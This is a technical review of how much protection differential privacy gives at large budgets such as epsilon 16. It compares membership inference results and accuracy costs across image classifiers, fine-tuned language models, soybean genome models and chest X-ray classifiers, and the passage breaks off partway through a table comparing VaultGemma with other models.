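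Jayaraman and Evans are too harsh on budgets of 10 to 50 when they conclude that settings which keep a model accurate give little effective privacy. They count every member the attack found as exposed, but an attacker who flagged 5% of the pool at random would find 500 members, more than the attack found in any of the private models at those budgets. Against the logistic regression at ε = 10, the attacker would flag 500 non-members along with 329 members, so most of those flagged would be non-members.

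The attack works badly at strict thresholds, so the low counts don't prove that the models were safe. At ε = 1,000, the attack had an advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) of 0.40 against the neural network at its own threshold, equivalent to being right 70% of the time, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it found only 269 members. Carlini and colleagues later found the same weakness in error-based attacks. Jayaraman and Evans warn that they tested only a few attacks and that "attacks only get better".

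Their experiments also show that the same ε can correspond to very different amounts of noise. They calculated the total privacy loss in four ways, from simple addition to the Rényi method, which is closely related to the moments accountant. Simple addition overstates the loss over many steps, so it requires far more noise to reach the same ε. For logistic regression on CIFAR-100 at ε = 50, the attack found 16 members when the noise was calculated by simple addition and 445 when it was calculated by the Rényi method. With simple addition, the attack found a similar number, 413, only when ε was raised to 1,000. A model trained with a budget of 16 in an old paper may therefore have had much more noise added than one trained with the same budget today.

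### The experiment at ε = 16

Leino and Fredrikson gave their attacker a complete copy of the model, including its weights. They reasoned that a model uses odd features to classify the training data it has memorised. In their example, a face-recognition model had been trained on a photograph of Tony Blair with a distinctive pink background. It recognised Blair by his face in new pictures but by the background in that photograph. An attacker who notices this has evidence that the photograph was in the training data. To find such features, the attacker trains a second model on similar data, without needing any of the real training records, and compares how the two models use each feature.

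The researchers tested classifiers on nine medical, financial and image datasets, without noise and with DP-SGD at ε = 0.25, 1, 4 and 16, keeping δ below 1/n. To show that organisations use large budgets, they cite the ε of 16 that Tang and colleagues found in Apple's software. Apple's budget covers a day of telemetry with local noise, while the budgets in these experiments cover a whole training run with central noise, so they are hardly comparable.

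At ε = 16, the attack sometimes did about as well as it did against the unprotected model. On the breast cancer, diabetes and face datasets, the noise protected members less than dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. The noise also made the models less accurate.

Two of those three results are weak evidence against large budgets. On the breast cancer and diabetes data, the attack was right only 52.3% and 51.9% of the time against the unprotected models, so noise had almost nothing to remove. On three other datasets, the models trained at ε = 16 learned nothing useful, so they had little to leak. The CIFAR-10 model classified 9.3% of new pictures correctly, while random guessing would give 10%. The budget alone can't explain that failure, because Nasr and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8 that got more than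 70% right.

The face, hepatitis and German credit datasets offer a fairer test, and they gave three different results:

- **Faces.** The attack was right 61.9% of the time without noise, and noise at ε = 16 helped little. The noise also cut the model's accuracy on new faces from 84% to 46%.
- **Hepatitis.** The private model was as accurate as the unprotected one. Noise made the attack less successful, but it still did at least as well as an older attack had done against the unprotected model, which was 55.3%.
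- **German credit.** The noise gave a good defence, and the model's accuracy barely changed (69.8% against 70.1%).

Leino and Fredrikson conclude that a fairly large ε can be reasonable, because real attackers fall well short of the theoretical limit, but that the privacy benefit may disappear if ε is too large. They add that the right value depends on the dataset, and suggest that developers attack their own models to find it.

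At least at small budgets, the attacks in this study came closer to the theoretical maximum than the researchers thought. The best accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 53.5%, on the face data, and the researchers compared it with a maximum of 64.2%. That maximum comes from a loose formula that allows perfect accuracy once ε exceeds 0.69. The tighter formula, 1/(1 + e^−ε), gives 56.2%, so the attack achieved more than half of the possible gain over guessing. At ε = 16, the attack does fall well short of the maximum. One release with Gaussian noise allows up to 92.7% accuracy, while the attack's accuracy on the face data was only about 62% even without noise.

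### Why a stronger attack found more protection

Carlini and colleagues later tested their Likelihood Ratio Attack on models trained with DP-SGD. The attack is much stronger than those of 2019, but budgets of 8 and above still weakened it. This result seems to contradict Leino and Fredrikson's warning because the two studies measured protection differently.

Leino and Fredrikson asked whether adding noise made the attack less successful. The answer depends on how much the unprotected model leaked, and several of theirs leaked very little. The Likelihood Ratio Attack found many members in unprotected models, so there was a lot of leakage for noise to reduce.

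They also used different scores. Leino and Fredrikson reported how often the attacker was right on average, while Carlini and colleagues looked at the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. A small leak can show up in the first score and almost disappear in the second. Suppose an attack is right 55% of the time and its evidence follows a bell curve. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would find only about 0.23% of members, barely more than the 0.1% expected from blind guessing. Depending on the score, a reader could conclude from the same attack that the model still leaks or that the defence works.

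These differences don't explain the result on the faces, where the unprotected model did leak and the noise hardly helped. That attacker could read the model's weights, whereas the Likelihood Ratio Attack uses only the model's outputs. The result on the faces therefore matters more to a developer who publishes a model's weights than to one who only lets users query it.

### Fine-tuned language models

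Developers often adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a smaller and sometimes private dataset. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 news articles from the AG News dataset and compared four methods. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Prefix-tuning and P-tuning also keep the original weights fixed, but train a few extra inputs that influence the model's output.

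The attacker could only query the model. They prompted it to generate text, trained a reference model on that text, and then measured how much an article's probability under each model changed when a few of its words were changed. If the model has memorised the article, the probability tends to drop sharply, and by more than in the reference model.

Without noise, the attack's AUC was 0.978 for full fine-tuning, above 0.80 for LoRA, and about 0.60 for prefix-tuning and P-tuning. With noise, it fell to about 0.58 for all four methods and stayed close to that across the range of budgets, which included ε = 1, 10 and 50. In a related test with an inserted secret code, even ε = 50 greatly reduced memorisation after full fine-tuning or LoRA.

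Du and colleagues suggest that a little noise is enough to destroy the signal the attack uses, so adding more makes no difference. This is plausible, but the measured AUC of 0.58 is about the highest that even a worst-case attacker, who knows every other record, can reach against Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5. An attacker who can only query the model is unlikely to do as well. Some of the 0.58 may therefore come from other differences between the member articles, which came from the collection's training set, and the 1,000 non-member articles, which came from its test set. If so, the real leakage is even smaller, and the attack is too crude to show whether ε = 50 leaks more than ε = 1.

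Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, tested newer models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They turned the hospital records of diabetes patients into short narratives and fine-tuned the models on them with LoRA, using budgets from 0.5 to 8 and δ = 10^-5. They mainly wanted to test a controller that adjusts the clipping and noise during training, but they also ran membership inference attacks on every model, using the probability it assigned to each record.

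Most of the AUC scores were between 0.33 and 0.40, at every budget. An attack that scores below 0.5, the AUC of blind guessing, is still informative, because reversing its guesses would turn an AUC of 0.35 into 0.65. At ε = 0.5, differential privacy limits any attack to an AUC of about 0.62, even with its guesses reversed. So either the noise failed to provide the stated guarantee, or the scores reflect something other than membership, such as a difference between the two sets of records. Khadangi and colleagues also didn't attack a model trained without noise, so their results can't show how much the noise helped.

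### Soybean genomes at ε = 200 and ε = 10

In 2025 the US standards agency NIST invited researchers to attack models it had trained with federated learning on genetic data. Four simulated organisations each trained a neural network to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. Each had far fewer plants than variants, which makes it easy for a model to memorise its training data. NIST provided three versions of each model: one without noise, one with ε = 200, labelled "low privacy", and one with ε = 10, labelled "high privacy". Both private versions used δ = 10^-5.

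de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the attack that scored highest against the first two versions. The attacker is the central server, which can query every client's model and has persuaded one client to reveal its training data. The attack works in four steps:

1. Seven simple classifiers each estimate, from a model's answers, how likely a record is to be a member.
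2. The attacker adds the model's error on the record as an eighth piece of evidence.
3. A final classifier learns to combine all eight from the colluding client's records, whose membership the attacker knows.
4. The attacker adjusts this classifier for each of the other clients, using records that certainly weren't in the training data.

The attacker had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. Guessing would get about 19 right. The attack got 39 right without noise, 28 at ε = 200 and 18 at ε = 10. The result at ε = 200 is about 2.4 standard errors above guessing, so it probably reflects a real leak.

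De Carvalho Bertoli also measured the models' accuracy, simulating 50 rounds of federated training at each privacy level and varying how many times each client went through its data per round. Without noise, the shared model predicted the seed colour correctly about 93% of the time. At ε = 200 it was right 80% to 85% of the time. At ε = 10, the budget that stopped the attack, the model learned little. Its accuracy ranged from 16% to 47%, when guessing among the four colours would give about 25%.

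NIST's challengers attacked different models from the simulated ones. NIST trained the attacked models for 100 passes through each client's data, which encourages memorisation and helps the attacker. Besides adding noise, the private versions used a different optimiser from the unprotected one and a different way of normalising signals inside the network, and DP-SGD clipped their gradients. Some of the fall from 39 correct answers to 28 may come from these changes.

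Nobody in the challenge tested a budget between 10 and 200. A single Gaussian release at ε = 16 needs about two thirds as much noise as at ε = 10, and more than five times as much as at ε = 200. A soybean model trained at ε = 16 would therefore probably behave more like the one at ε = 10, with little leakage and poor accuracy. Training on more plants would help accuracy, because the same noise affects the model less when each batch contains more examples.

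### The results nearest to 16

In the table, only the first row has a budget of 16. For the other studies it gives the budgets closest to it.

| Study | Model and data | ε (δ) | Score | Without noise | With noise | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and Fredrikson | Classifiers on nine datasets | 16 (below 1/n) | Attack accuracy | 52% to 87% | Little changed on some datasets, much lower on others | 50% |
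| Jayaraman and Evans | Neural network, CIFAR-100 | 10 and 50 (10^-5) | Members found at 5% false positives | 73.5% | 1.1% and 1.9% | 5% |
| Jayaraman and Evans | Logistic regression, CIFAR-100 | 10 and 50 (10^-5) | Members found at 5% false positives | 7.0% | 3.3% and 4.5% | 5% |
| Jayaraman and Evans | Logistic regression, Purchase-100 | 10 and 50 (10^-5) | Members found at 5% false positives | 7.2% | 2.7% and 4.1% | 5% |
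| Du and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning, news | 10 and 50 (not stated) | AUC | 0.978 | About 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Du and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, LoRA, news | 10 and 50 (not stated) | AUC | Above 0.80 | About 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Khadangi and colleagues | Llama and Mistral, LoRA, patient records | 8 (10^-5) | AUC | Not tested | About 0.35 in most runs | 0.5 |
| de Carvalho Bertoli | Neural networks, soybean genomes | 10 and 200 (10^-5) | Records assigned correctly | 53.4% | 24.7% and 38.4% | 26% |

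The scores in different rows aren't comparable with each other, but each can be compared with guessing. Scores fell most in models that had memorised their data heavily, such as the neural network on CIFAR-100 and the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. The evidence that large budgets protect training data is strongest for models like these.

### The records that averages hide

Most of the scores in the table are averages over thousands of people. In 2024 Michael Aerni and colleagues argued that such averages can hide severe leaks about the few most exposed records. A defence that protects almost everyone may still fail to protect a patient with a rare disease, who would often be harmed most by a leak.

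Leino and Fredrikson's attack on an unprotected classifier of handwritten digits was right only 52.1% of the time overall. But when they raised the threshold so that the attack flagged only the records it was most confident about, at least 75% of the flagged records were in the training data. The classifier's accuracy on new digits was within 1.1 percentage points of its accuracy on the training data, so it showed almost no sign of memorisation.

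The soybean results show the same effect in a model trained with noise. For the colluding client, de Carvalho Bertoli knew which records were members and could measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. At ε = 200, the combined attack found 4 of the 13 members while wrongly flagging at most one of the 103 non-members. A simpler attack that used only the model's error found none, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested that ε = 200 protected all the members.

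At ε = 10, neither attack found any of the 13 members. With so few members, the true detection rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. For one Gaussian release at ε = 10 and δ = 10^-5, a worst-case attacker can detect at most about 37% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment is consistent with very good protection, but it is too small to rule out a detection rate more than half that limit.

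The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all members. If one person in 10,000 is completely exposed and the rest are perfectly safe, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, a difference few experiments could detect. Audits measure the risk to a particular record, but usually one inserted for the test. None of the studies in the table measured this risk for individual ordinary records, so they support claims about typical members of a dataset and provide much less evidence about its outliers.

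The formal guarantee applies to every record separately, so at ε = 1 it limits the risk to a patient with a rare disease as tightly as the risk to anyone else. At ε = 16 the limit is so loose that the patient has to rely mostly on membership inference measurements, which are least informative about people like them.

### Stronger attacks on fine-tuned models

Attacks on fine-tuned language models improved considerably between 2025 and 2026. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the public model it was fine-tuned from. It uses only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. Across these places, it adds up the increases in the correct token's log-probability caused by fine-tuning and divides them by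 the total of the decreases. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data.

The wrong guesses are informative because training pushes the model hardest towards correct tokens that it considered unlikely. The push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave the correct token, so it is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.95 when p is 0.05. A text outside the training data gets no direct push. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the correct token moved up the model's ranking at 69% of the wrong guesses in texts from the training data, compared with 52% in other texts. Where the model had guessed correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%.

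On the same GPT-2 model, the new attack by Ilić and colleagues found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the attack that Du and colleagues used. Du and colleagues' finding that noise reduced the AUC to about 0.58 therefore applies to an attack that is no longer the best available. At ε = 1, the guarantee means that a better attack could score almost no higher. At ε = 10 and δ = 10^-5, the limit on the AUC for a Gaussian release is about 0.92, so a better attack could in principle score much higher. Ilić and colleagues didn't add noise to any of their models, so it is still unknown how well their attack would work at ε = 10 or 16.

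### How the fine-tuning method changes the leak

Ilić and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same news articles. The table gives the share of members their attack found at a 1% false-positive rate, without noise in any model.

| Model | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

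For the smallest model, LoRA without noise reduced the attack almost to guessing, with an AUC of 0.553. That is slightly lower than the 0.58 that Du and colleagues measured after adding noise to GPT-2 XL. A developer who chose LoRA because it takes less computing might therefore have gained as much practical protection as one who chose DP-SGD with a large budget. This protection doesn't have to make the model worse, since LoRA predicted new text about as well as full fine-tuning in Du and colleagues' experiments without noise.

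However, LoRA's advantage shrinks as models grow and varies between datasets. On AG News, the attack found 46.7% of the members in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA, compared with 39.4% in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. These figures show that model size and the choice of data can outweigh the fine-tuning method, which Ilić and colleagues call the main determinant of risk.

Training for longer also increases the leak. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the attack found 54% of members after one pass through the data and 90% after three. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which removing duplicates from the training data cut the amount of memorised text that a model produced by a factor of ten. ε does not reflect any of these choices, except that more training steps require more noise for the same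 budget.

It is hard to predict which parts of a model are safest to train. Leino and Fredrikson suggested that training only the last layers on private data would reduce leakage, because their attack worked much better when it could use every layer. Xiong and colleagues report the opposite for language models in one comparison of fine-tuning methods, where training only the final layer led to the most memorisation and methods that add small trainable parts led to less.

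LoRA without noise has no ε, so nothing limits what a better attack might find. Adding noise sets a limit, which matters even at ε = 16 for models that memorise heavily. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new attack found 98.1% of the members in the fully fine-tuned Llama 2. If a Gaussian curve describes the training run, a budget of ε = 16 with δ = 10^-5 would limit any attack to finding 42.7% of members at that rate, and a budget of 8 would limit it to 7.7%. In the fully fine-tuned GPT-2, the attack found 33.1% of members at the same false-positive rate. This is already below the limit for ε = 16, so that budget would not guarantee any reduction in what the attack found.

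## What the noise costs in accuracy at budgets near 16

The noise that limits an attacker also makes a model less accurate, by an amount that depends on much more than the budget. A published average at ε = 16 loses almost no accuracy. At ε = 8, image classifiers have scored from 2 to more than 30 percentage points below the same model trained without noise, depending mainly on the amount of training data and on pretraining. Few researchers have measured accuracy at ε = 16. In the clearest such experiment, raising the budget from 8 to 16 improved a language model's factual accuracy by 2.2 points on one set of topics and 0.1 points on another.

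### Why a model pays more than a statistic

Suppose a trusted collector asks 1,000 people a yes/no question and half say yes. Sampling alone gives the published share a standard error of 1.58 percentage points. With the noise multipliers calculated earlier for a single release (3.73 at ε = 1 and 0.34 at ε = 16), the privacy noise adds an error of 0.37 points at ε = 1 and 0.034 points at ε = 16. Even at ε = 1, the total error rises only from 1.58 to 1.62 points.

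A training step releases far more numbers about the same people. If a model has a million weights, DP-SGD adds separate noise to each of the million numbers in the update. The length of that noise vector is the noise multiplier times the square root of a million, or about 3,700 at ε = 1 and 340 at ε = 16, in units of the clipping length. The signal is the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients, each with a length of at most 1. Its length can reach 1,000 only if all the gradients point in the same direction, and it is usually much shorter.

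The direction on which the examples agree still stands out, because the noise along any single direction is only 3.7 or 0.34. The harm comes from the other 999,999 directions, in which the update moves the weights at random. To limit the damage, the engineer has to take smaller steps. If the model's error curves equally in every direction, the progress that one step can make falls to

S² / (S² + R²)

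of what it would be without noise, where S is the length of the signal and R the length of the noise. With a signal of 1,000, a step keeps about 90% of its progress at ε = 16 and 7% at ε = 1. With a more realistic signal of 100, it keeps 8% at ε = 16 and less than 0.1% at ε = 1.

This calculation is pessimistic, because changes in most directions barely affect what a large network predicts. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) compared a 16-layer and a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10. The deeper one was more accurate at every budget tried except ε = 1, where the two were almost equal. This contradicted what many researchers had believed for years, that private training needed small models because the noise grows with model size.

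Training fewer weights still helps in many cases. Khadangi and colleagues used LoRA, which cut the number of weights that received noise about a hundredfold and so made the total noise vector about ten times shorter.

### Steps, data and batches

The multipliers of 3.73 and 0.34 are for one release, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps. If every step uses all the data, the multiplier has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 100 steps needs a multiplier of about 37 at ε = 1 and 3.4 at ε = 16.

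More data reduces the noise. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, point out that an average over fewer records needs more noise for the same guarantee, because each record has more influence on it. For training, the approximate formula for μ given earlier leads to a simple rule. When the noise multiplier is well above 1, the noise in the average gradient, in units of the clipping length, is about

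√T / (μ × n),

where T is the number of steps and n the number of training examples. Ten times as much data therefore means a tenth of the noise. Raising ε from 8 to 16 raises μ from 1.67 to 2.91 and cuts the noise by about 43%, which is also what a developer would get by staying at ε = 8 and collecting 74% more data. To match the noise at ε = 16 with a budget of 1, the developer would need about eleven times as much data.

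This rule does not include the batch size, but larger batches improve private training in practice because the rule fails for small ones. When each step uses a tiny share of the data, the noise multiplier cannot fall much below 1 without exposing the examples in the batch, and dividing that noise by a small batch size leaves the average gradient noisy. Increasing the batch size reduces the noise in the average until the multiplier has to rise in proportion, after which larger batches stop helping. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) likewise attributes the sharp pictures from one of its private image generators to a training set of three million images and batches of 16,384.

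### What clipping distorts

Clipping also lowers accuracy, even without noise. Suppose the gradients of five examples along one direction are 10, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1.2, so ordinary training moves the weight in the direction that helps the first example. With a clipping length of 1, the 10 becomes 1, the average becomes −0.6, and training moves the weight the opposite way. Examples the model handles badly tend to have the longest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most.

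A long clipping length avoids this distortion but requires proportionally more noise, which De and colleagues describe as a trade-off between bias and variance. They note that a wide range of clipping lengths gives nearly the best accuracy, as long as the length is short enough and the engineer adjusts the step size to match. This suggests that in most private training, noise reduces accuracy more than clipping does.

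As the budget grows, clipping accounts for a larger share of the accuracy loss, because a larger ε reduces the noise but leaves the clipping in place. In *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on how close a private run gets to a point where the model stops improving. The part of the limit that comes from noise shrinks as training goes on, but the part that comes from clipping does not.

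### Why local systems need a larger epsilon

In the earlier survey of 10,000 people, randomised response at ε = 1 gave a standard error of about 96 people, against 1.4 with central noise. The local error falls to 14 people at ε = 4 and reaches 1.4 only at about ε = 8.5. Reporting a choice among many options takes an even larger ε, as Cyffers showed with the example of a phone that reports one of 3,790 emoji. A local system therefore often needs a budget of 8 to reach ordinary accuracy, while the same budget in a central system would give far more accuracy than a simple count needs.

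Local noise would be much worse for training a model. If each of 1,000 devices added noise to its own million-number gradient at ε = 16, the noise in the sum would have a length of about 11,000, while the signal would have a length of at most 1,000. This is one reason the models in the earlier list of deployments were mostly trained with central noise, even when the data stay on people's phones.

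### Image classifiers trained from scratch

De and colleagues set the reference results for images in 2022. They trained a 40-layer network on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with δ = 10^-5 and no other data. Its accuracy on new pictures was 56.4% at ε = 1, 65.9% at ε = 2, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Similar networks exceed 95% without noise. Each doubling of the budget added between 7 and 10 points, and the gains were not yet shrinking at ε = 8, so accuracy could still rise noticeably at ε = 16, which De and colleagues did not test.

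How they trained the network mattered about as much as the budget. At a fixed ε = 8, their starting version reached 50.8% on pictures set aside for checking, and five changes raised this to 79.7%:

- replacing a common normalisation method, which mixes information between examples and so breaks the privacy analysis, added 15.5 points;
- raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 added 3.7;
- standardising the network's weights added 1.2;
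- using 16 altered copies of each picture added 7.2;
- averaging the weights over the course of training added 1.3.

The altered copies cost no privacy, because the software averages their gradients before clipping, so each picture still counts once.

The comparison is even sharper on ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories. The best published accuracy without extra data was 6.9% at ε = 13.2, until De and colleagues reached 32.4% at the much tighter budget of ε = 8 with a larger network and better methods. Later work raised the ε = 8 result to 39.2%, according to Cyffers, while the best models without privacy reach about 90%.

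Newer results on CIFAR-10 look much better but come with weaker protection. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, reached 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4 without extra data. Their method treats the labels as public and protects only the pictures. During training it replaces the probabilities that the network assigns to each category with a random draw centred near them, and computes the error from that draw. Rao and colleagues define the privacy mechanism on those probabilities, but the weight updates also depend on the picture through the network's earlier layers, which get no noise, so it is not obvious that the same ε covers the finished model. Because the protection differs, their figures are not directly comparable with those for DP-SGD.

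Published accuracies may also be somewhat too high. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) could match a competitor's reported results only by choosing the training settings on the test images, which it describes as common practice in the field. De and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 settings on separate images, but they did not count the trial runs toward the privacy budget.

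### A plateau at about 8

Meng and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a variant of DP-SGD that gives more protection to the layers that leak most. Accuracy improved markedly as ε rose, then levelled off from about ε = 8. At ε = 3 the noise made the calculations unstable, and training sometimes collapsed.

De and colleagues trained a working model on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and were still gaining almost 8 points between 4 and 8, so neither limit comes from the dataset itself. The training settings probably explain both. Meng and colleagues used batches of about 1% of the data, or 500 pictures, whereas De and colleagues used 16,384 for their best result. With small batches, extra budget reduces the noise multiplier only slowly. Clipping bias also remains, and Meng and colleagues found more of it with shorter clipping lengths. They do not seem to have adjusted the step size to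 the clipping length, so part of that effect may come from smaller steps.

With a similar setup, raising epsilon from 8 to 16 would weaken the privacy guarantee without improving accuracy. Increasing the batch size first would be a better use of a developer's effort.

### Starting from public data

Public pretraining can narrow the accuracy gap between private and non-private training more than raising the budget does. The developer first trains the model without noise on data treated as non-private, then uses DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private data. This leaves the model little to learn from the noisy steps.

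Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, first tried large-scale training with differential privacy on ImageNet. Starting from a network trained on pictures of places, they reached 47.9% accuracy at ε = 10, compared with 75% for the same network without privacy. De and colleagues (2022) started from a network trained on four billion labelled pictures owned by Google and reached 86.7% at ε = 8, compared with 88.5% without privacy. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reported 88.5% at ε = 8.

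Pretraining helps less when the private dataset is small. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) adapted a pretrained network to a range of tasks with about 1,000 training images each. The table compares some of its results with those of De and colleagues. The last column shows the accuracy gap between ε = 8 and no noise, which is the most that a larger budget could be expected to recover.

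| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No noise | Gap above ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch, 50,000 pictures | 56.4% | 73.5% | 81.4% | Over 95% | About 14 points |
| ImageNet, pretrained, 1.3 million pictures | 84.4% | 86.0% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained, 1,000 pictures | 3.4% | 23.2% | 38.5% | 71.7% | 33.2 points |
| Flower species, pretrained, 1,000 pictures | 10.4% | 70.4% | 89.3% | 98.7% | 9.4 points |
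| Satellite images, pretrained, 1,000 pictures | 79.2% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% | 2.9 points |

Raising the budget to 16 could add little accuracy to the pretrained ImageNet model, which had already come within 1.8 points of its best. It could help much more for CIFAR-100 with 1,000 pictures (about ten per category), where accuracy was still rising, gaining 15 points between ε = 4 and 8. The soybean models that stopped learning at ε = 10 are a more extreme case of the same shortage of data. So developers with data on the fewest people often have the most to gain from a loose budget.

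Cyffers objects that many experiments treat ImageNet or CIFAR-100 as public data for pretraining and then adapt the model to CIFAR-10, although the collections overlap. A model that has already seen very similar pictures will score well regardless of the noise. If the public data contain copies of private records, the privacy calculation should include those copies too. The objection applies strongly to De and colleagues' 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, which they obtained after pretraining on ImageNet.

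### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a better test, because they differ from ordinary photographs and hospitals have real reasons to protect them. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers to detect five findings in chest X-rays from five datasets. They tried five sets of starting weights:

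- random weights;
- weights trained on labelled photographs;
- weights trained on 1.7 billion web images without labels;
- weights trained on 153,255 X-rays from another hospital collection;
- weights trained on those same X-rays with DP-SGD at ε = 7.93.

The table gives the AUC for detecting the findings, averaged over the five datasets and expressed as a percentage, so that guessing scores 50.

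| Starting weights | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Labelled photographs | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Unlabelled web images | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| X-rays | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
| X-rays, with DP-SGD | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 84.4 |

Pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs added 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1, compared with 2.6 points without differential privacy. Raising the budget from 1 to 9 added 5.8 points for the model pretrained on photographs but only 0.9 for the one pretrained on X-rays.

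The rows are flat, so a budget of 16 would probably change little here. The model pretrained on X-rays was still 4.1 points below its noise-free version at ε ≤ 9, so most of its loss remained after a ninefold increase in the budget. Some of that loss must come from parts of private training other than the noise, such as clipping. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also found that seven private runs did best after a single pass through the data. They suggest that these models began as working classifiers and that further noisy training did more harm than good.

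Training fewer weights recovered about half of the score lost to noise. On two of the datasets, LoRA with the X-ray weights scored 92.5 and 81.0 at ε ≤ 1, compared with 90.5 and 78.0 when training every weight and 94.3 and 83.5 without noise. In these results, changing the method at ε ≤ 1 affected scores more than varying the budget up to 9.

Pretraining on X-rays creates another privacy problem because those images also came from patients. Protecting them with DP-SGD lowered scores by about 5 points at every budget. The resulting weights still did better than weights from photographs at every private budget and on every dataset, and better than weights from web images in 18 of 20 comparisons.

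### A language model at ε = 16

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured accuracy at ε = 16 directly. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. The articles included 231 on science and 124 on AI, all newer than the model's original training data. Each privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 512 tokens, so a long article counts as several units.

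After training, the researchers gave the model a title and asked it to write the article. Software split the result into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The table shows the average share of correct claims.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
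| Fine-tuned, no noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Raising the budget from 8 to 16 gained 2.2 points on the AI articles and 0.1 on the science articles. Both gains are smaller than the uncertainty in each average, about four points either way.

Without noise, fine-tuning improved the model's scores by 4.8 points on AI topics and 4.0 on science. At ε = 16 the gains were only 0.9 and 1.5 points, so most of the benefit was lost even at this loose budget. At ε = 8 the AI score was slightly below the original model's, which may be chance.

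Human checkers found a larger loss of accuracy than the software did. Five computer science students judged claims from 30 AI-written articles, chosen because the software had rated the private and ordinary models similarly on them. Among the better articles, the real Wikipedia text supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the model trained at ε = 16. The sample is small, but the students often agreed with each other and less often with the software.

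Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, also does not show this loss. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. At ε = 16, the private model often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary one while making more false claims about the same topics. Khadangi and colleagues reported that adjusting the clipping and noise during training lowered perplexity by 5.4% on average at the same budget, but improvements of that kind may not make a model more truthful.

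Ramesh and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model's lower confidence. They counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90% of the probability for the next token. The count was higher for privately trained models and grew as the budget tightened. A model that spreads probability over more tokens is more likely to write a plausible but false detail. The noise did not damage what the model had already learned, since its accuracy on articles from its original training data barely changed.

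### VaultGemma and the scaling laws

Private fine-tuning protects only the data used in that last stage. In *VaultGemma*, Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) trained a model entirely with DP-SGD at ε ≤ 2. The table compares it with Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without noise, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The first four rows come from the VaultGemma Team and the last two from Ramesh and colleagues.

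| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
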